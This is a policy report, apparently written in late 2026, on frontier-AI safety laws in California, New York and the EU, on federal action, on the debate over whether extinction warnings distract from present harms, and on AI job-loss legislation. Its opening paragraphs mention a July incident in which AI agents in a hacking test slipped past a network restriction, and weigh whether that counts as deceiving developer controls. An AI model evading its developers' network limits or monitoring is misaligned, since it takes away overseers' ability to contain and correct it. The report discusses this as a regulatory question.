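The law requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms. Three of them require death, bodily injury or a disaster on the scale described above, and the break-in caused none of these. The fourth is a model using deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exemption for tests may not apply. Lawyers could also dispute whether agents that slip past a network restriction are "deceiving" anyone.

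The vetoed bill was better on this point. It would have required a report within 72 hours whenever a model did something no user had requested, or technical controls failed critically, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. That wording fits what happened in July fairly well, but it would also have produced more reports of minor events, as broad definitions usually do.

The Office of Emergency Services has to publish anonymous, aggregated information on incidents every year, starting in January 2027. Companies' incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so until the first summary appears, outsiders can't tell how many incidents, if any, companies have reported.

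### New York copies California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a separate project. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm DWT.

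Hochul had doubts about the bill as well. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators agreed to align it with California's law, and she signed the amendments in March 2026.

The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, therefore has the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same two thresholds and nearly the same duties. It differs mainly in speed and enforcement:

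- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The clock starts when they know enough to reasonably believe one has happened, even if they have not confirmed it.
- Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the scheme and can write further rules, and the large developers pay its costs.
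- No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years.

In the disclosure statement, the company identifies itself, its owners and some people to contact. This is the closest any American state has come to a licence, but the office does not decide whether the model is safe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has only recently built the means to administer and enforce it. The new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the registration portal, which opened on 10 November, and notes that New York will also keep incident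 reports secret. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Some New York politicians already want more oversight. On the day of the first hire, Hochul raised the idea of a "kill switch" for AI. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes this as following California's lead while Congress fails to act. A shutdown rule limited to copies under a developer's control would not cover other copies, the same gap as in SB 1047. In November, StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a proposal for independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possible limits on computing power.

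Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It requires the audit that California dropped, but the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

### The European code

The European Union has gone further than any American state. Its AI Act puts binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice from July 2025 explains in detail how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

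The code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code uses the broad definition of loss of control, which applies even if nobody has been hurt.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signatories to the Act's code of practice must set their own levels of acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments, and may proceed with a model only if it stays within them. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. The July attack would fit that wording more easily than California's, although OpenAI's lawyers might dispute that too.

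The European Commission's AI Office enforces the duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, whereas a Californian court could impose at most $1 million for one violation. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that the Commission had also appointed a 60-member scientific panel to support enforcement, including Yoshua Bengio, the lead author of the international safety report.

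| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage | Same as SB 53 | Four named systemic risks, including loss of control |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million revenue | Same as SB 53 | 10^25 operations |
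| Main duty | Don't release a model at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Same, plus registration | Assess risks and keep them within stated limits |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
| Highest fine | 30% of training compute cost | $1 million per violation | $3 million per repeat violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
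| December 2026 | Vetoed | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force |

None of the American laws in the table regulates what AI does to jobs, competition or democracy. California comes closest on competition, because SB 53 also plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and others who can't afford their own. Three of the 14 people designing it represent labour organisations. But that part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it.

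In Europe, the rule on harmful manipulation covers some threats to democracy, and a separate part of the AI Act regulates "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties on loss of control are already in force, but companies have at least another year to prepare for the hiring rules.

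### What Congress has considered

Congress has not passed an equivalent of these laws. The most serious attempt in 2026 is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released as a 269-page discussion draft in early June. Transformer called it the best AI safety bill so far.

The draft takes its definition of the problem and its disclosure duties largely from California and New York. It adds auditors licensed by CAISI, which would receive $100 million a year. The auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, as well as whether the developer followed its own rules. The June text did not require companies to act on an auditor's advice, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would. That would come close to giving private auditors a veto over dangerous work, which no American law now gives them.

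The bill would impose duties on frontier AI companies to address catastrophic risk. It also deals with jobs, but only by setting up research to produce better statistics on how AI affects the labour market.

In return, states would lose the power to regulate the "development" of AI models for three years. They could still regulate "deployment", but the line between the two is unclear, and critics feared the draft would also override some child safety laws. Several safety groups opposed the draft for this reason, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had said SB 53 was too weak to be a federal standard. SB 53 gives way to federal law where they conflict, so a weak federal act could leave Californians with less protection than they have now.

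Transformer expected the draft not to advance. House Democrats didn't want to hand Republicans a success before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders had their own doubts. The Democrats' concern about the midterms ended in November, when they won. But any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again.

### The government acts without a new law

The toughest action any American authority took against a frontier developer in 2026 did not depend on a law about AI catastrophes. At the start of June, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary system in which companies would give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out any licensing requirement, but Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that week that it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing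 regime".

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

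A violation of SB 53 could have cost Anthropic $1 million, while the Commerce Department took the company's best products off the market for 19 days. The department's action was binding oversight, but outsiders could not check it against a definition of the harm or a threshold. The administration classified details of how the voluntary system would work and in November was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information. A company can't easily meet a standard it doesn't know, and the public can't tell whether the government is guarding against loss of control or something else.

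Testing before release also comes too late for a model that a company is already using internally. In the Transformer article, the policy analyst Dave Kasten pointed out that Anthropic's staff had used its Mythos model for about a month before the government knew of it. SB 53 does cover internal use, but it requires a confidential summary only every three months.

### The warnings of September

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter argued that governments should have a way to slow development before they need one, but it did not ask anyone to stop. Anthropic had similarly called in early June for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development.

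Jacob Coxon, 27, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first stage of training, in which models learn from vast amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic because he considered it more careful. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives" (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel).

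Amodei's call for a slowdown came four days later. Its one concrete commitment was to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, and he asked other companies to do the same. Altman promised similar oversight at OpenAI, with details to follow. Amodei also suggested that companies agree on common standards and said he supported some kind of cooperation with government.

All of this was voluntary. Given the prisoner's dilemma that Jones describes, a company's promise to slow down means little unless someone can check that all the others are slowing down too.

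Trump was asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or accept more regulation. He answered that "very negative forces" were raising fears of "things that won't happen". He left room for unspecified guardrails, but his main concern was staying ahead of China, "because whoever wins AI wins". He and Amodei disagree about how likely the risk is and about which danger matters more. Someone who shares Trump's view of China could accept Amodei's account of the risk and still reject a slowdown that applied only to American companies.

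The UN Security Council also discussed AI that month, but discussions there place no duties on companies. In early October, Rao (2026) reported in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that the White House still showed little interest in regulation. One of the field's founding researchers had just argued in the *Financial Times* that governments should treat AI like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

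### The accord and Amodei's answer to it

On 29 September, 16 days after dismissing the warnings, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with the heads of leading companies. Despite its name, the accord isn't specifically about superintelligence. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

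The accord's commitments are voluntary but now have deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The order is odd, since the auditors are due a month before the standards they presumably need to audit against.

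Even so, the accord calls for outside audits, which California's binding law, SB 53, does not. The earlier SB 1047 included them, as do the Illinois law, the Obernolte-Trahan draft and the proposals for a second RAISE Act. Six of the richest companies in the industry have now accepted outside audits in principle, but not a penalty for failing to hire an auditor or for ignoring one.

Amodei's November plan would turn much of this into law, including the inside evaluators Anthropic had volunteered to accept. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

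The waiting period is the only measure here aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. It would give people two or three months to examine a model before its successor depended on it. OpenAI's staff took almost that long to understand the signs they first saw in late May, so it might be just long enough for a problem of that kind. It would be far too short to solve alignment, and Amodei does not claim otherwise.

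The companies disagree about whether the government should be able to block training. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint under which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not "approve or block deployments". Amodei would let the government intervene earlier and block training. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", though OpenAI's milder version would probably have drawn the same criticism.

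Some of the voluntary promises may be more enforceable than they look. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both penalise a large developer for failing to follow its published framework and for making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company wrote outside audits or a waiting period into its framework, state law would require it to follow through, even without a federal law. The company could later remove these commitments if it explained why within 30 days.

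## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Critics worry that legislatures will spend their limited time on fears of runaway AI and not get to biased hiring software or lost jobs. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis, which holds that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Evidence can support or weaken this causal claim, but for years most people on both sides asserted their view without offering any.

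### What the critics claim

In June 2023, weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They dismissed "fearmongering narratives" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial also argued that doomsday talk adds to the harms by feeding a race between nations to develop AI, and that this race encourages investment, weakens calls for regulation and makes a catastrophic war with AI-powered weapons more likely.

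Timnit Gebru made a similar charge that year, calling the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. On Democracy Now! in October 2026, she said that executives who market faulty systems as superintelligent are trying to avoid being held "liable through existing laws".

In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender accuses companies of telling people to "look over here" instead of at environmental destruction and exploited labour. Lennard adds that people overlook data centres and AI weapons when they argue only about whether AI will bring apocalypse or redemption.

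Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made AI's real harms worse. But Marcus welcomed Jacob Coxon's resignation thread because it showed outsiders what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking. He wanted journalists to separate what Coxon had seen from Coxon's guesses.

In the version of this argument that matters most for regulation, El Louadi says that talk of extinction draws policy attention and funding to rules nobody can design yet, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. The scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls this second effect "epistemic extortion".

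Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied to the editorial that people can worry about two things at once. They added that the two kinds of risk are connected. If addictive algorithms are damaging people's mental health, for example, society will be less able to deal with other threats. Both men had led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were defending their own field. Their main point is true of people, but it is less obvious that it applies to institutions, since a committee has limited time for hearings.

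Fear of AI doesn't have to weaken the demand for regulation either. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* to fear AI and regulate it aggressively. The article appeared on the same day as Lennard's.

Talk of extinction could displace other concerns in people's minds, in the news, or in institutions that divide up legislative time, staff and research money. The best evidence is about people's minds, but displacement would do the most damage in institutions.

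### The argument in steps

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' case as a formal argument. Its premises are that talk of existential risk has four effects and that, if it has those effects, it distracts from real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Supposed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
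|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since the money could help with both problems |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | In part; they are prominent, but so are academics and others | Probably not; they already had money and power | It could, but companies in many industries do this |
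| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics | Somewhat, if they also play down current harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | The evidence suggests not | The evidence suggests not | In principle |

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and could easily have caused both the rise in funding and the alarm about extinction.

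The paper's conclusion about companies is less convincing. Its evidence is that Google withdrew an image generator in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, and that OpenAI allegedly used restrictive agreements to keep staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. But a company can do either and still prefer to talk about the distant future.

Some of the verdicts are also out of date. In September 2026 the heads of four leading companies publicly backed a slowdown because of future dangers, and three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk. The third and fourth effects therefore do happen, at least sometimes. But critics would still have to show that present harms got less attention as a result, and Swoboda and colleagues find the least support for that step.

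The paper concludes that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", which is weaker than calling them false. It accepts that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that useless. One author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, one of the campaign groups that critics accuse of causing the distraction. Readers therefore have good reason to check the paper's examples, most of which are public events that anyone can look up.

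### An experiment with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis directly in three online experiments, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

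Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI as an existential threat, another only about its immediate risks, and the third only about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same kind of prose.

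Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third study, they used all three questions.

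The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. The adjusted P value shows how easily chance could produce such a result, adjusted for the large number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Without the adjustment, three or four of the 69 tests would be expected to give a value below 0.05 by chance, even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
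|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
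| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction, but did not seem to distract them from immediate risks. Distraction should have lowered their ratings of those risks. Six of the seven results for immediate risks went up instead, although only one of those increases was statistically reliable.

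The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The change is small, at less than 5% of the scale's range. The third study asked more people the same question and found a rise of 0.11. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that the true effect in that study probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so it does not support a fall as large as 0.42.

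Still, chance would not easily explain the gap between the two results. Half the participants in the second study lived in Britain, and each person rated one statement of each kind, whereas people in the third study rated them all. Either difference might help explain the gap. Even if the two studies are given equal weight, the average fall is about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so there is little distraction to worry about.

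In the third study, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms can include human extinction. Participants may have let likelihood influence their ratings of impact.

The experiments can't show what happens in institutions. A participant can raise one rating without lowering another, but an agency that hires a specialist in loss of control has less money for a specialist in discrimination. The participants also read only five headlines, while legislators and donors may hear the same warnings for years. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to a real trade-off, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the separate ratings. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*,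 Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also read the evidence as counting against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

### What the public puts first

When pollsters ask about dangers one at a time, most people are worried about most of them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) brings together several polls from 2025, including a June survey by the Seismic Foundation of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. An older YouGov poll used the exact words of the 2023 statement on extinction.

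| What pollsters asked about | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI will permanently put too many people out of work | Americans, Reuters/Ipsos, 2025 | 71% concerned |
| People could use AI to stir up political chaos | Americans, Reuters/Ipsos, 2025 | 77% concerned |
| AI's effect on jobs and employment | Five countries, Seismic, June 2025 | 57% concerned |
| AI's disruptive effect on relationships | Five countries, Seismic, June 2025 | 60% concerned |
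| "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war | 1,001 US voters, YouGov, July 2023 | 70% agreed |

In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, roughly the same share as for jobs. But respondents didn't have to choose between these concerns. A person can agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be "a global priority" without giving up any other priority, especially when the wording places it "alongside" others.

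The results change when people have to rank their concerns. In the Seismic survey, respondents put AI well below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The pattern isn't limited to people who know little about AI, since only 3% of AI scientists in *Nature*'s April 2026 feature ranked extinction as their top worry. For most of the public, AI competes for attention mainly with problems that exist without it.

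All the public polls in the table predate the break-ins of July 2026 and the warnings that followed in September. Concern about runaway AI may have risen since then, and people may now rank it differently.

### Which warnings move people to act

Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work at a campaign agency and a think tank. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand rules to prevent it. To find out which warnings would help, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

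Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

With only three messages on each theme, a single bad one can spoil the average, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health. The other two mental health messages averaged zero. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher. Jobs also look less promising in the focus groups than in the test. People cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely saw it as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

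The test can't show that one concern displaces another, because it forces people to choose between concerns, so when jobs score higher, something else must score lower. But the results do suggest that talk of extinction is a poor way to distract the general public. Despite the pause letter, the statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit, Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

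Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that people who fear extinction talk about jobs and children instead. This would use present harms to build support for rules against future ones, which is nearly the reverse of what Gebru and Bender describe. The approach could fail if voters are satisfied with a law that protects their jobs but does nothing about runaway AI.

People who come to hear the whole argument respond differently. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens to kill everyone. Kestin then raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

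About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimate, six lowering it and 54 leaving it unchanged. Agreement that extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

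These people chose to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they don't represent the public. AI researchers who answered almost the same question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement on extinction. The speaker also co-wrote the study, and some of the audience may have felt they should look persuaded.

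Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. An hour of argument can therefore make some interested people more worried, while five headlines or a slogan may not. But Kestin and Soares didn't ask about present harms, so nobody knows whether the audience became less concerned about jobs.

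### What the news covers

It is easier to imagine talk of extinction crowding out present harms in a newspaper than in a reader's mind, because editors have limited space. Hoes and Gilardi accept that alarmist coverage of AI often focuses on existential themes. A faulty hiring tool is harder to get on air than a warning like Coxon's. After he resigned, he told CNN's Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years.

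Broader comparisons suggest the opposite. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news coverage with the research papers in a large database of AI risks kept at MIT. Researchers write more about technical failures, while journalists give more weight to misinformation, deliberate misuse, and economic and environmental damage. Misuse ranked second among types of risk in the news and third in the papers, though 71% of the papers mentioned it.

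More recently, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) reports that an OECD study of AI incidents in the media found growing coverage of fakes, child safety, cyberattacks and fraud, and disruption to jobs, though attention to each theme rose and fell over time. Incident reports favour harms that have already happened, so such a count will miss most articles about extinction. The study does show that reporters kept covering present harms while warnings about extinction were circulating.

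Neither comparison establishes cause. Coverage of present harms could have grown, but by less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Researchers could test this by checking whether stories about discrimination or job losses became rarer in the weeks after a major warning, such as the September essays, while other news stayed the same.

### Legislatures, staff and grants

In 2023, Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, did the earliest systematic analysis of institutions, which Swoboda and colleagues cite. He is closer to the people who fear extinction than to their critics. He examined what had happened to policy, public interest and funding after existential risk became prominent that spring.

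President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. The Bletchley summit fits the distraction hypothesis better, since three of its four discussions of risk were about subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald replied that international meetings suit global dangers, much as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave litter to local councils. In any case, later summits shifted away from existential risk.

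Google searches for present harms, and for the people and organisations that campaign on them, mostly held steady or grew. Grunewald also used a statistical model to estimate how searches about existential risk affected these other searches. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero, though searches about existential risk seemed to reduce searches about copyright a little and increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. The model accounts for general interest in AI but assumes that no hidden factor drove both kinds of search. That assumption is unlikely to hold, so the estimates are weak evidence in either direction.

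In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

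These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but foundations plan months ahead. A few grants from 2023 can't show where research money went over the next three years, or how much the same groups would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

*Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by American states' AI committees with academic papers on how people interact with computers. Similar shares discussed misinformation (44% of the reports and 46% of the papers). But none of the reports covered AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human goals, while 48% of the papers did.

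Those committees neglected some present harms, including the worry that AI makes people value human effort less, but this can't have been because they were preoccupied with runaway AI. At least part of the neglect must therefore have another cause. However, counting topics is only a rough measure of attention, and a committee report is not a law, but California and New York have both legislated on loss of control.

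California is also the clearest case of a government acting on both kinds of risk, since Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on known risks as well as the law on catastrophes.

Britain offers a better example for the critics. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025, they chose between the two concerns within one public body, ruling out work on bias but letting it continue testing for loss of control. But fear of extinction is unlikely to explain the decision, because ministers wanted the institute to concentrate on security and governments were losing interest in existential risk at the time.

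The European Union's timetable looks similar, since the EU postponed its rules on hiring software but not its duties on loss of control. Legislators had put both into the same Act, so concern about one did not stop them from legislating on the other. A critic could reasonably ask why the more familiar harm has to wait longer, but blaming the delay on talk of extinction would require evidence that officials moved staff or time from the hiring rules to loss of control.

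Arvind Narayanan, who helped Lazar make the case for urgent risks in 2023, no longer accepts the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year before. He thought the fear of distraction had proved unfounded for political coalitions as well as for individual opinion. He believed that campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. He still thinks present harms matter more, a view that usually goes with the distraction argument.

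The hypothesis also applies to present harms. If a legislature's time is fixed, time spent on deepfakes leaves less for runaway AI. A critic who calls either topic a distraction has already judged that it matters less, and counting bills or grants can't settle that. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone could read the same state committee reports and conclude that everything else is the distraction.

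## Jobs and wages as a competing claim on regulators

The laws on catastrophic risk do not help workers whose employers replace them with AI, so unions and their allies want separate laws. These would require employers to report the jobs that AI replaces, let workers bargain over how employers use it, and fund retraining and longer unemployment benefits. Some people also want to tax automation.

### What workers' advocates want

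Among responses to job losses from AI, reporting requirements have advanced furthest. Large American employers already have to give advance notice of mass layoffs. On 30 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 951, which adds a disclosure about AI to those notices in California. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), it applies when automation wholly or substantially causes the job losses. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the 60-day notice period and the penalties don't change.

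New York has also asked employers since 2025 whether AI contributed to their layoffs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice in the first year cited AI. An employment lawyer told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Nationally, however, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all the cuts it counted. The more likely explanation for the difference is that employers talk about AI more freely to investors than on a government form, though it is possible that none of those layoffs took place in New York.

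Connecticut's version took effect in October 2026, and California's starts in July 2027. In the U.S. Senate, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would make large companies and federal agencies tell the Department of Labor when they lay people off because of AI, and the department would publish the totals. Its sponsors are Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican who also co-wrote one of the bills on loss of control. The bill went to committee in November 2025, and three House members introduced their own version in June 2026. Neither has become law, and both lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

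Newsom signed three other workplace laws on the same day. One bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based solely on software, and requires a person to check the decision against other information when the employer relies mainly on software. Another restricts surveillance that infers workers' emotions. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the dismissal law and the reporting law because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The case for these laws doesn't depend on a forecast about AI, since a badly designed program can already get someone fired.

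The unions' main demand, a law making it easier to form a union, predates the technology. Gruenberg (2026) reports in *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress* that an expanded version of this law, the PRO Act, heads their programme for January, along with the first rise in the federal minimum wage since 2009. In *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, the Economic Policy Institute and the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute argue that workers know best how AI affects their jobs. Unions have already negotiated limits on surveillance and some protection against displacement. The Democrats won the midterms, but President Trump could still veto the PRO Act if Congress passed it.

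Two think tank papers, the Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* and the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, go further and favour bargaining across a whole industry instead of one employer at a time. That would help workers whose own workplace has no union, but it would be a large change to American labour law.

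Two more modest bills, neither yet law, cover retraining and income support. In December 2025 Warner proposed tax incentives for employers who train their staff towards recognised qualifications, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). Senator Ron Wyden's bill of October 2026 would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, as CBS News reports in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

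In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff recommended a "robot tax" on large companies, with the money going to workers harmed by AI. Such a tax would have the same problem as New York's checkbox, but to a greater degree. Someone would have to decide which software replaced workers and which only helped them, and employers would pay more if they admitted to replacing workers.

### What has happened to employment

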